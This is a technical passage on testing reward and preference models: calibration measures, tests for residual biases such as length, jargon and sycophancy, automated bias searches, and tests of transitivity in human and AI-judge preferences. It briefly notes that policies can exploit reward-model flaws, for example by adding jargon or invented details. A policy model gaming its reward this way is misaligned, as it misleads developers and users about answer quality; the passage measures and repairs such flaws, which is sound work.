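These checks don't work on training data that the network has nearly memorised. Suppose that the longer response won 60% of the training pairs too, and that the network gives every recorded choice a probability of 99%. Its average prediction for the longer response is then 0.6 × 99% + 0.4 × 1%, or 59.8%. The gap between the prediction and the actual rate almost vanishes, as it would for any other way of grouping the pairs. Even without memorisation, fitting pushes the residuals towards zero along the network's own last-layer features. It doesn't force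 the average residual to be small on held-out pairs.

### Grouping by the prediction itself

If the analyst groups the pairs by predicted probability instead of length, the result is a calibration curve. Its horizontal axis shows the average prediction in each bin, say from 70% to 80%, and its vertical axis shows how often the response actually won. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, give or take sampling error. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the curve into one number, the average size of the gap:

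$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\,\bar{y}_b - \bar{p}_b\,\right|$$

Bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions, $\bar{y}_b$ is the share of wins in it and $\bar{p}_b$ is the average prediction.

The order of the responses also matters. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses data in which the second item is always preferred, so its calibration curves cover only half of the probability range. *RewardUQ* avoids this by entering every comparison twice, the second time with the responses swapped and the label reversed. The extra copies add no information, so they shouldn't count towards the standard errors. They also cancel out any tendency of raters to favour the response they see first, so an analyst interested in that bias has to test for it separately.

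A low ECE is easy to get. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that a model that always predicts the average has an ECE of zero. If every comparison is entered in both orders, such a model answers 50% every time. The paper also uses the Brier score, the average squared raw residual, which penalises uninformative predictions. In the example with facts and poems, the faulty model and the true probabilities both have an ECE of zero, but their Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.17. A Brier score of 0.21 alone wouldn't show that the model is faulty, because even the true probabilities score above zero.

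In small samples, ECE overstates miscalibration because sampling error makes every bin's absolute gap positive. With 1,000 pairs spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 3 percentage points. Simulating votes from the model, as in a posterior predictive check, gives the ECE to expect under perfect calibration for a particular dataset.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of the Bradley–Terry reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2. Each prompt in this benchmark comes with four responses, one of them correct. They converted scores to probabilities with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to longer lists and gives response $i$ this chance of being the best:

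$$\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}+e^{r_4}}$$

The formula in the paper's appendix omits the exponentials, which are needed because Bradley–Terry scores can be negative. The researchers pooled the predictions for all four responses, sorted them into ten bins of equal width and computed the expected calibration error (ECE). They left out one category of prompts, which have several correct answers.

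Calibration correlated strongly but not perfectly with the overall benchmark score, so some models did better on one measure than on the other. The correlation was strongest for safety and for "focus", which tests whether a response addresses the question, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that safety and focus come in degrees, which a model's confidence can track, whereas one small mistake makes a mathematical answer wrong.

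They conclude that calibration captures a dimension of quality beyond accuracy. That is plausible, but part of the correlation may follow from arithmetic alone. If two reward models both assign an average probability of 90% to the response they score higher, and one is right 85% of the time and the other 70%, the more accurate one is bound to look better calibrated.

The labels in RewardBench 2 also record which answer is correct, not how often raters chose it. If raters would pick the correct answer 70% of the time and a reward model predicts exactly that, its measured error is still 30 points, because the label puts the correct answer at 100%. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well these models predict raters' choices.

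Thies and colleagues also prove that good calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee good calibration on longer lists. In one example, all six orderings of three items are equally likely, but the model assigns a probability of one third to one ordering, one third to its reverse, and one twelfth to each of the rest. Every pairwise prediction is 50%, which is correct. Yet the model gives the item in the middle of the two favoured orderings a 17% chance of coming first, when the true figure is 33%. A developer who uses a reward model to pick the best of several responses should therefore check the calibration of its predictions about which response comes first.

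Miscalibration hardly matters for training a policy if it only changes the scale of the scores. If every score gap is twice as large as it should be, the model is overconfident everywhere, but doubling $\tau$, the weight of the penalty for departing from the reference policy, cancels the error exactly, because the best policy depends only on $r/\tau$. Developers already tune $\tau$ by trial and error. No choice of $\tau$ can cancel an error that favours longer responses, so a developer has more reason to worry about the 11-point gap in the length bin than about the same gap spread evenly over all predictions.

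### Searching for patterns

An analyst who suspects several features can test them together. A convenient way is a logistic regression on held-out votes that includes the reward model's own score gap:

$$\text{log-odds}(A) = s\,(r_A - r_B) + b_1\,(f_{1A} - f_{1B}) + b_2\,(f_{2A} - f_{2B}) + \dots$$

Here $f_1$ might be length and $f_2$ the number of list items. If the preference model is right, $s$ is 1 and every $b$ is zero. An $s$ below 1 means the model is overconfident, and a negative $b_1$ means it overrates length. Including both features helps separate their effects, since long responses tend to contain more lists. The features can be crude. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length by counting characters and the use of paragraphs by counting blank lines.

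Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, provide indirect evidence that measurable features of a response can explain some of a reward model's errors. They trained ten language models as reward models on Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. All ten stayed below 0.74 on a measure of how well a model's scores separate chosen from rejected responses, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then gave the models four extra inputs: the length of the response, whether it was a refusal, how toxic it was and how similar it was in meaning to the prompt. Every model improved, and the best reached 0.84, so these features could predict some of the text-only models' errors. But they trained the models on the text and the features together, so the result doesn't show which feature would have predicted the text-only models' residuals, or in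 which direction.

The language model that wrote an answer can serve as a feature too. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers from two language models and each language model gets a rating from its wins. Zhu and colleagues scored answers to 805 questions, averaged the reward model's predicted probability that one language model beats the other, and compared that average with the win rate implied by the difference between the two ratings. The gap between the two rates is the average residual of a bin, obtained without a vote on any of the individual pairs of answers.

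They found that reward models overrate certain language models, notably a preference-tuned version of Google's small Gemma 2. When this model was compared with GPT-4o-mini, the worst of five reward models had a win-rate gap of at least 32 percentage points. Part of the gap may arise because the questions differed from those Arena users asked. But correcting the scores also improved that reward model's accuracy on another benchmark. The researchers added a constant to the scores of GPT-4o-mini's rival to bring the win rate into line, relabelled their data with the corrected scores and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on chat questions in RM-Bench rose from 68.7% to 73.9%, compared with 68.9% after retraining on the uncorrected labels.

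Reward models' errors on RM-Bench depend strongly on style. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the easy setting, and the incorrect response has it in the hard setting. The five original reward models in Zhu and colleagues' study were right 82–91% of the time in the easy setting and 37–50% in the hard one. An overall accuracy of about 70% would have hidden this difference. *SteerRM* (2026) cites RM-Bench's finding that many reward models are close to chance in the hard setting.

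When the analyst has no particular feature in mind, a second model can look for one. In a residual prediction test, the analyst trains this second model on half of the held-out comparisons to predict the reward model's residuals, then checks its predictions $g_i$ on the other half:

$$T = \frac{\sum_i g_i\, e_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2\, p_i(1-p_i)}}$$

If the preference model is right and the votes are independent, nothing can predict the residuals, and $T$ behaves like a draw from a standard normal distribution. A value of 4 means that the second model has detected a real pattern, which the analyst still has to identify. A value near zero means only that this second model detected no pattern with this much data.

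In research on algorithmic fairness, a predictor is called multiaccurate if its average residual is close to zero in every group from a large collection, such as long responses, medical questions and refusals. It is multicalibrated if the same is true at each level of prediction within each group. Multiaccuracy can miss errors that offset each other. Suppose the longer response wins 70% of the time throughout a group, but the model predicts 90% for half of the pairs and 50% for the rest. The average residual for the group is zero, as multiaccuracy requires, but the model isn't multicalibrated because it is off by 20 points at both levels.

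A model that fails either standard can be repaired by finding a group where the residuals don't average to zero, adjusting the predictions there, and repeating the process. In a reward model, the adjustment has to change each response's own score, because a correction that depends on the pair as a whole would improve the predicted votes but couldn't serve as a reward.

### False alarms

If an analyst tests 100 irrelevant features at the 5% level, about five will look significant, and the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99%. Among 100 bins of 400 pairs each, with predictions around 71% and no real error in any bin, the largest gap between predicted and observed rates will typically be about 6 points. If the analyst reports only that bin, the reward model will convincingly appear to have an error related to an irrelevant feature, such as the use of semicolons.

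The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 100 features has to reach 0.05% instead of 5%. The length bin would pass easily. But the correction requires an accurate count of the tests, which is hard to give after a week of looking at graphs. It also doesn't correct exaggerated gaps, since features pass partly because their gaps happened to be large in this sample. It is safer to search in one sample and test the few features that pass in a separate one. The semicolon gap would average zero in the second sample, and a real gap would average its true size.

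### Flattery, fluff and fog

A feature can also predict errors because it occurs alongside something else. Technical terms, for example, are common in answers by people who know the subject. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate five features: length, structure (mainly the use of lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user too readily) and vagueness.

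For each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, rewrite each answer to strengthen the feature, and then rewrite that version to remove it. They discarded the original answers and compared the two rewrites, so that both versions would have any side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair. The researchers then scored the pairs with four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data.

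On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of the raters on 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement exceeded 50% for vagueness and jargon, and was lowest for structure, at about 15%. Bharadwaj and colleagues call the disagreement rate "miscalibration", but it isn't a measure of calibration in the usual sense, because it uses only which response scored higher and ignores the predicted probabilities. This makes it hard to interpret when raters are divided. If each rater had a 60% chance of preferring the wordier version, a perfect reward model would always score that version higher, but would still disagree with a majority of three raters 35% of the time.

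The raters were badly divided on some features. The paper's agreement rates imply that, among pairs with a clear majority, all three raters agreed on only 14 of 89 pairs for length and 19 of 85 for sycophancy, both below the 25% expected from three coin tosses. For vagueness, all three agreed on 56 of 98 pairs, but the researchers judged those pairs themselves because the questions required expertise, and they knew what the study was about.

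As with residuals generally, the averages are more convincing than the individual verdicts. The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60% of pairs, while the raters' majority preferred it in 34%. For jargon, the figures were 48% and 21%. The reward models' 90% preference for lists was close to the raters', and their preference for sycophantic answers was slightly weaker than the raters'. A bias toward flattery that the raters share leaves no residual, so this result doesn't rule out such a bias in the reward models.

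Bharadwaj and colleagues also computed how strongly each feature correlates with preferences in these pairs. The average correlation was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for the raters, so the reward models tended to give higher scores for features the raters mildly disliked. To find the source of this mismatch, they examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data. When only one response used a list, raters had chosen that response 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

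The raters in the training data thus slightly favoured jargon, while those in the experiment clearly disliked it. Differences in the people and questions may explain some of this. A more likely reason is that jargon in ordinary responses comes with expertise, and the rewriting removed that link. If so, a reward model could give points for jargon itself and still have no residual on ordinary pairs with jargon, because jargon does predict the raters' choices there. Held-out ordinary comparisons would not reveal this error, which starts to matter when a policy learns to add jargon without the expertise.

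To repair the reward models, the researchers took training pairs in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and left the labels unchanged. They then trained the models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. For the structure and jargon features, they also included some ordinary comparisons. Average disagreement with the raters fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often the reward models and the raters favoured the altered version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general benchmark, hardly changed.

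| Feature | Change in disagreement with raters, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from zero. The intervals may be too wide, since they treat the results before and after the repair as separate samples, though both used the same pairs. But the increases for structure and sycophancy make sense. The reward models hadn't overrated those features, so training against them pushed the scores away from the raters' preferences. It would have been better to check the sign of the gap first and repair only the features that the models overrated.

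Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art, and found that biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist. They also found two new biases: a preference for the styles of particular language models and a sensitivity to the order of answers.

### Automatic searches

A language model can propose attributes that no researcher would have thought to test. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used this approach on Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. They gave a language model a set of responses with their rewards and asked which attributes the high-scoring responses shared. Other language models then rewrote responses to add or remove each attribute. The researchers kept the attributes that raised the reward but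 made the response worse according to a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had a language model propose variations on them.

The search ran separately on 20 topics. To limit false alarms, the researchers tested the final candidates on a validation set with a Bonferroni correction, removed duplicates and harmless attributes by hand, and fixed a list of 17 before looking at a third set of prompts. Ten of the 17 held up on the third set for both the reward model and the judge. An analyst who had stopped at validation would have reported all 17. The seven that failed weren't necessarily false alarms, since the last test was stricter and combined the results from three different rewriters.

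Strangely, on questions about politics, the reward model gave higher rewards to responses with three spaces between words. The search found this pattern by starting from a response that happened to contain a typo. Spelling mistakes and repeated words lowered the reward, but when the language model varied the idea further and tried extra spacing, the reward went up. More worryingly, on questions about events that never happened, adding invented details to the answer raised the reward by 2.5 on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that difference corresponds to a 93% chance of winning, but the judge preferred the version with invented details only 16% of the time.

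The results also depended on the topic. Across a broad mixture of prompts, bold text was the only one of seven formatting features that the reward model favoured. On requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists, which a test on the mixture alone would not have shown. The study's main weakness is that it measures gaps between the reward model and another AI system acting as judge. The examples look undesirable, but only human votes would show how large the residuals are.

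In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to explain why a reward model scores one response above another, and tested the explanations by rewriting the responses. If an explanation is right, adding the feature it names to the lower-scoring response should raise that response's reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower that one's. Even the best version of the explainer passed both tests less than half the time, so a plausible explanation is of little use until someone has tested it. From 50 pairs of responses, they found six suspicious patterns in the scores of one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, including higher rewards for padding, for restating the user's question and for precise-looking statements of uncertainty.

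They then repaired three reward models much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, but also trained each model on an equal amount of ordinary preference data as a control. On a benchmark of attempts to exploit reward models, RM-Mistral-7B improved from 70.2 to 78.7 with the targeted data and to 76.2 with the ordinary data, so most of its gain came from training on more comparisons rather than from targeting them. For the other two models, the targeted data beat the control by 3.1 and 0.4 points.

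Searches can also start from the labels. *UNMASK* (2026) looks in RewardBench 2, without using a reward model, for surface features that predict which responses are labeled good. Length and formatting were the strongest predictors in the "focus" category, and in the safety category every response with an apologetic refusal had the same label. A reward model that has learned these shortcuts will do well on the benchmark and leave no residual there. In the category for precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features was significant. The labels in that category either follow no surface pattern or follow one that the search could not express.

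## Does one score per response fit the way people compare responses?

A developer can fix a preference model's bias towards length or jargon by changing the scores, but some mismatches between the model and its raters can't be fixed this way. Even with only three responses, raters can make choices that no set of scores could produce.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring A to B equal A's score minus B's. If we go round a triangle, from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, every score enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

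$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$$

The three log-odds must therefore sum to zero, so any two determine the third. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, each log-odds is 0.85. A must then beat C with log-odds of 1.69, or 84% of the time.

Suppose that C beats A 60% of the time instead. The log-odds round the triangle are then 0.85, 0.85 and 0.41, which sum to 2.10. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives A a 53% chance against B, B a 53% chance against C, and A a 57% chance against C. Each probability is off by about 17 percentage points, and the fit ranks A above C although raters prefer C. The fitted scores are 0.13, 0 and −0.13, so the three responses look almost equally good, but small gaps matter in training. With $\tau = 0.1$, as in the earlier example, a policy that started out equally likely to produce A and C would end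 up producing A about 15 times as often as C.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that scores can reproduce a set of choice probabilities exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Xing also shows that the fitted ranking can be wrong even when the majorities are consistent. Suppose A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. A should rank first, but the Bradley–Terry fit puts B first and gives A only a 47% chance against B. This happens because, when every pair has the same number of votes, the fitted scores rank responses by their total wins, and B has the most wins from beating C so often.

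Xing attributes this to raters' limited attention. Raters may easily see that C is worse than B, for example because C is incoherent, while A's advantage over both lies in facts that take effort to check. When a difference in quality is hard to see, the Bradley–Terry model gives the responses similar scores, even if the difference is large.

### Rankings, scores and curves

Violations of the zero-sum rule differ in how much they damage. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, set out the standard conditions, which apply whenever A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time:

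- Weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least half the time.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C.

A moderate version only requires A to beat C at least as often as the smaller of the two probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies all three conditions. It also assumes a logistic link, which determines A's exact probability of beating C from the other two probabilities.

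| A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | What can describe the choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 84% | The Bradley–Terry model |
| 73% | 73% | 75% | One score per response, with another link |
| 70% | 70% | 60% | A ranking, but no scores |
| 70% | 70% | 40% | No ranking |

The row with 73%, 73% and 75% is the mixed pool from the beginning, in which half of the raters toss a coin. Its choices violate the logistic link but not strong transitivity. With one score per response, a curve that levels off at 75% instead of 100% fits all three figures exactly. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) estimates such a curve by alternately fitting the scores for a given curve and the best rising curve for those scores. If the misfit disappears when the curve is estimated this way, the logistic link caused it.

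The traditional alternative to the logistic curve makes little difference. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) describes the Thurstone model, which has the same structure but uses the normal distribution's curve. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the Thurstone model predicts that A beats C 85% of the time, compared with 84% under the logistic curve.

No rising curve fits the row with 60%, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps and so can't have a lower probability than either of them. The responses in that row still have an order, which may be enough for a developer who only wants to pick the best one. But training a policy depends on the sizes of the gaps, and no sizes fit this row. The preferences in the last row don't even give an order.

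### Counting cycles and measuring misfit

Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed counting cyclic triads in 1940. Their method works with a single vote on each pair. When a pair has several votes, it uses only the majority, so a 51–49 result counts the same as 95–5.

In 1951 the statistician Frederick Mosteller published a test for the Thurstone model that compares observed proportions with fitted ones. The equivalent for the Bradley–Terry model is the familiar chi-square statistic:

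$$X^2 = \sum_{\text{pairs}} \frac{n\,(\hat{p} - p)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

where $n$ is the number of votes on a pair, $\hat{p}$ is the observed share and $p$ is the fitted probability. With $K$ responses and every pair compared, the statistic has $(K-1)(K-2)/2$ degrees of freedom, the number of pairs minus the number of free score gaps. Three responses leave one degree of freedom, for which the 5% cutoff is 3.84.

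If 100 votes on each pair split exactly as in the cyclic example, each pair contributes about 11 and the total is 34, so the model clearly fails. With the same shares but only 10 votes per pair, the total is 3.4, which is below the cutoff. A developer who stopped there would keep a model that is wrong by 17 percentage points on every pair. The test has only about 45% power with 10 votes per pair and needs about 24 per pair to reach 80%.

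Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, develop a more general test. They mainly consider comparisons with a margin, as when a rater says how much better one response is. They split the average margins into a linear part, which scores can produce, and a cyclic part, which scores cannot. The same split works for log-odds. In the example, dividing the sum of 2.10 equally among the triangle's three sides gives a cyclic part of 0.70 on each. Subtracting it leaves 0.15, 0.15 and −0.29, which sum to zero apart from rounding.

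The linear part alone would give A a 53.7% chance of beating B, slightly more than the 53.3% from the maximum likelihood fit. Okahara and colleagues explain that, for win-or-lose data, the fit is the closest set of *probabilities* that scores can produce, so it may not recover the linear part of the log-odds exactly.

Singh and Davidov's statistic adds up the squared residuals over all compared pairs:

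$$R = \sum_{\text{pairs}} n_{ij}\,\big(\bar{y}_{ij} - (\hat{\mu}_i - \hat{\mu}_j)\big)^2$$

where $\bar{y}_{ij}$ is the average margin of $i$ over $j$ and $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the fitted score. They find the cutoff by simulating what $R$ would be without a cyclic part. In one experiment with 30 items and 10 comparisons per pair, they put a cyclic component into only two triads. Counting cycles in the manner of Kendall and Babington Smith detected the fault 8% of the time, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. A count that also took account of the margins detected it 50% of the time, and $R$ detected it 82% of the time.

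When comparisons are spread unevenly across pairs, the pairs with few comparisons add noise that can keep $R$ from detecting a fault. In another simulation, where the fault lay among the heavily compared pairs, the power was 11% with every pair included and 68% when Singh and Davidov left out pairs with fewer than ten comparisons.

For win-or-lose votes, they replace the average margin with the share of wins and the score gap with the Bradley–Terry probability. This version seems to work in their preliminary experiments, but they call it "not fully satisfactory" because it doesn't account for the binary nature of the votes. For a reward model, the older chi-square statistic is probably safer when each pair has plenty of votes. With fewer votes, an analyst can find the cutoff by simulating votes from the fitted model.

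Raters' majority preferences form a cycle only when the cyclic part of the log-odds outweighs the linear part, so a large misfit in any of these tests doesn't prove that such a cycle exists. In Xing's example, where A beats both of the others, the log-odds have a cyclic part but the majority preferences still have a consistent order.

### Datasets that can't reveal a cycle

Whether these tests can work depends on the comparison graph, in which each response is a point and a line joins each pair of responses that raters compared. Singh and Davidov prove that $R$ is always zero if the graph is a tree, meaning it has no closed loops. The scores can then match every observed margin, leaving no residuals to test. They conclude that detection requires a closed triad, three responses with all three pairs compared, whose margins don't sum to zero. This is slightly too strict, because longer loops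 can also be tested. If raters compare only A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, there is no closed triad, but by Xing's result the four log-odds still have to sum to zero.

Data with only two responses per prompt can't show whether one score per response is enough. Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons has this form. Whatever share of raters prefers one response to the other, some gap between their scores matches it. A cycle, in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, can only appear when at least three responses to the same prompt are compared, so adding prompts or collecting unlimited votes on each pair wouldn't reveal one. The reward model may still fit the data badly because its network has to use the same weights for all prompts, but that wouldn't be evidence against using one score per response.

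Collecting more responses doesn't help reveal cycles if each rater ranks them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked raters to rank between four and nine responses, then turned each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairs and 84 closed triads, but none of the triads can be cyclic, since a rater who places A above B and B above C has also placed A above C. The raters might have chosen differently if they had seen the pairs one at a time. Grading each response separately rules out cycles in the same way. Pooling several raters' rankings can still produce a cycle, even though each ranking is consistent.

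This makes it hard to judge methods that drop the single score. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes one, the General Preference Model, which can represent cycles because its preference for A over B doesn't have to be a difference of two scores. To test it, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructed cycles from UltraFeedback, whose responses have separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. A might beat B on honesty, B might beat C on helpfulness, and C might beat A on honesty. The resulting datasets, of 216 to 363 instances each, can show whether a model can learn a cycle, but they aren't evidence that raters produce cycles, since the researchers switched the criterion themselves.

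### How many votes a test needs

Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, ask how small a departure from the Bradley–Terry model any test can reliably detect. Their answer is a minimax result, so it holds for the best possible test in the least favourable case. For $n$ items with $k$ comparisons of every pair, the smallest detectable departure shrinks in proportion to

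$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{nk}}$$

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the true probabilities typically differ by $\delta$ from the closest ones the model allows. Each pair adds an amount of order $k\delta^2$ to the chi-square statistic, so the roughly $n^2/2$ pairs together add an amount of order $n^2 k \delta^2$. The chance variation in the statistic is of order $n$, so the misfit is detectable once $\delta^2$ is well above $1/(nk)$.

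By this formula, 20 responses with 10 votes per pair give about the same precision as 100 responses with 2 votes per pair, but they take 1,900 votes instead of 9,900. A developer can therefore save votes by using fewer responses and collecting more votes on each pair, provided that those responses show the fault. The formula gives only the rate at which precision improves, so the developer would still have to simulate the test to choose a number of votes.

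A fault confined to a few responses is harder to find in a large collection. Singh and Davidov show that their general test can't detect such a fault if the number of inconsistent triads grows more slowly than the number of items. Knowing which items to suspect helps a great deal. In a simulation with 200 items, where about half of the pairs were compared once each, a test that focused on the six suspect items found the fault 42% of the time.

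Votes on different prompts can also be combined. Under the Bradley–Terry model, with independent votes, the two directions in which a triad can be cyclic are equally likely:

$$\frac{P(A \succ B,\; B \succ C,\; C \succ A)}{P(B \succ A,\; C \succ B,\; A \succ C)} = e^{(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A)} = 1$$

This is true for every prompt, whatever the scores, so a developer can collect one vote on each pair for many prompts and check whether the cycles mostly run in the same direction. The labels have to mean the same thing across prompts. For example, A might always be the most detailed response, B the friendliest and C the shortest.

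If the probabilities in the cyclic example held for 100 prompts, about 33 triads would be cyclic, and about 29 of those would run in the same direction. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a split this lopsided has less than a one in 10,000 chance. The test takes 300 votes, which is the number needed to collect 100 votes on each pair for a single prompt, but it covers 100 prompts. It would miss cycles that run one way on some prompts and the other way on others.

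### Changing the list of options

The Plackett–Luce model uses one score per response to predict which response a rater will pick as the best from a list of more than two. In this model, the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on what else is on the list. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

One score per response can fail to predict choices when two responses are nearly identical, a well-known problem that the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1960 with two recordings of the same piece of music. Suppose raters split evenly between a terse answer and a detailed one, and a developer adds a second detailed answer almost identical to the first. All three answers get the same score, so the model predicts that each gets a third of the choices. But if the two detailed answers share the raters who like detail, the terse answer keeps half the choices and the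 others get a quarter each. The odds of the terse answer against the original detailed one then change from 1:1 to 2:1.

Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden published a test for this in 1984. The analyst first fits the model to all the choices. The analyst then removes one option from every list, discards the choices in which that option won, and fits the model again. If independence holds, the two sets of coefficients should differ only by chance. The statistic is

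$$H = (\hat\beta_R - \hat\beta_F)^{\top}\,(V_R - V_F)^{-1}\,(\hat\beta_R - \hat\beta_F)$$

where $F$ stands for the full lists, $R$ for the reduced ones, and $V$ for the estimated variances and covariances of the coefficients. It has a chi-square distribution in large samples, with as many degrees of freedom as there are coefficients to compare.

Take a single coefficient, the weight on length. If the full lists give 0.50 with a standard error of 0.05, and the reduced lists give 0.65 with a standard error of 0.08, then

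$$H = \frac{0.15^2}{0.08^2 - 0.05^2} \approx 5.8$$

This is above 3.84, so the analyst would reject independence. The denominator is a difference of variances because the estimate from the full lists is efficient, meaning that no comparable estimate is more precise when the model is right.

The test needs coefficients that apply across many lists. If every response has its own free score, removing a third option leaves the ratio of choices between A and B unchanged, and the two estimates agree exactly. A reward model's last layer has thousands of shared coefficients, so it would be more practical to test a few features such as length. In small samples the difference $V_R - V_F$ can be negative, which makes the statistic meaningless. The test is also useless for lists of two, because removing one response leaves the rater with no choice to make.

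### What language models prefer

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports the most thorough recent test, which studied the choices of seven open-weight language models rather than those of human raters or reward models. The language models chose which of two jokes is funnier, which of two cities is larger, which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. Each task had 50 items, and each language model judged every pair many times, with four versions of the prompt and both orders of presentation.

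They ranked the items by overall win rate and measured how far each set of three fell short of strong transitivity. If the top item beats the middle one 80% of the time but beats the bottom one only 65% of the time, the shortfall is 15 points. Random variation also produces some shortfalls, so they compared the average shortfall with the averages in 1,000 simulated datasets. In the simulations, an item's chance of beating another rose with the difference in their overall win rates, and they estimated the shape of that relationship from the real data.

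The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly every combination of language model and task. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly chose to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each prompt and order of presentation, and the result was still significant at the 5% level every time. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities, which is too small to matter in practice, to 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas.

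Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain these choices under any form of independent noise, which is a little stronger than their test supports. Their simulations assume that differences in overall win rate approximate differences in score, but their derivation justifies this only when the scores are close. Some pairs of cities presumably differ so much in size that a language model almost always answers correctly, and the approximation may be poor for them. Noise that is correlated between similar items could also produce violations. But a cycle of clear majorities, as in the example of the athlete, is impossible under any curve.

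One proposed explanation for violations of strong transitivity is that each language model switches between several consistent orderings. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, third in two of its orderings and 41st in the dominant one. In most cases, a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single one. The mixture doesn't explain every violation. OLMo 3 7B had an excess shortfall of almost 8 points on half-lives, but its fitted mixture had only one ordering there, which can't violate strong transitivity.

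In the earlier film experiment, language models produced fewer cycles than the Bradley–Terry model predicts. This is compatible with Chawla and colleagues' result because the film study compared nearly deterministic answers with much noisier simulations, whereas Chawla and colleagues sampled answers repeatedly and estimated the noise from them.

### What AI judges prefer

A language model that judges other systems' answers may also be inconsistent. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), AI judges compared long answers to questions, and their preferences formed cycles in 4.7% of testable triads for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates are weak evidence about whether a single score fits, because single votes on three responses spaced 1 apart in score produce cycles 13% of the time even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, as calculated earlier.

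*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that averaging over the probabilities a judge assigns to its possible verdicts led to fewer cycles than taking the most likely verdict. Some apparent intransitivity therefore comes from reducing those probabilities to a single verdict.

*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* goes further and checks the fit. Two judges, GPT-5 and the open model M-Prometheus-14B, compared 20 language models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories. The researchers applied four diagnostics to each category: prediction of held-out verdicts, overall misfit, the largest standardized residual, and the size of the cyclic part. They called a category "likely misspecified" if at least two diagnostics gave a warning.

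| Judge | Likely misspecified | One warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| M-Prometheus-14B | 0 | 3 | 5 |

The Bradley–Terry scores predicted held-out verdicts slightly better on average than each pair's raw win rate did. This is mildly reassuring, but a raw win rate from a few dozen verdicts is noisy and not hard to beat. When the researchers kept only the prompts with the fewest cycles, the model was no longer likely to be misspecified in any category. That was almost bound to happen, because they had removed much of the evidence against the model before testing it.

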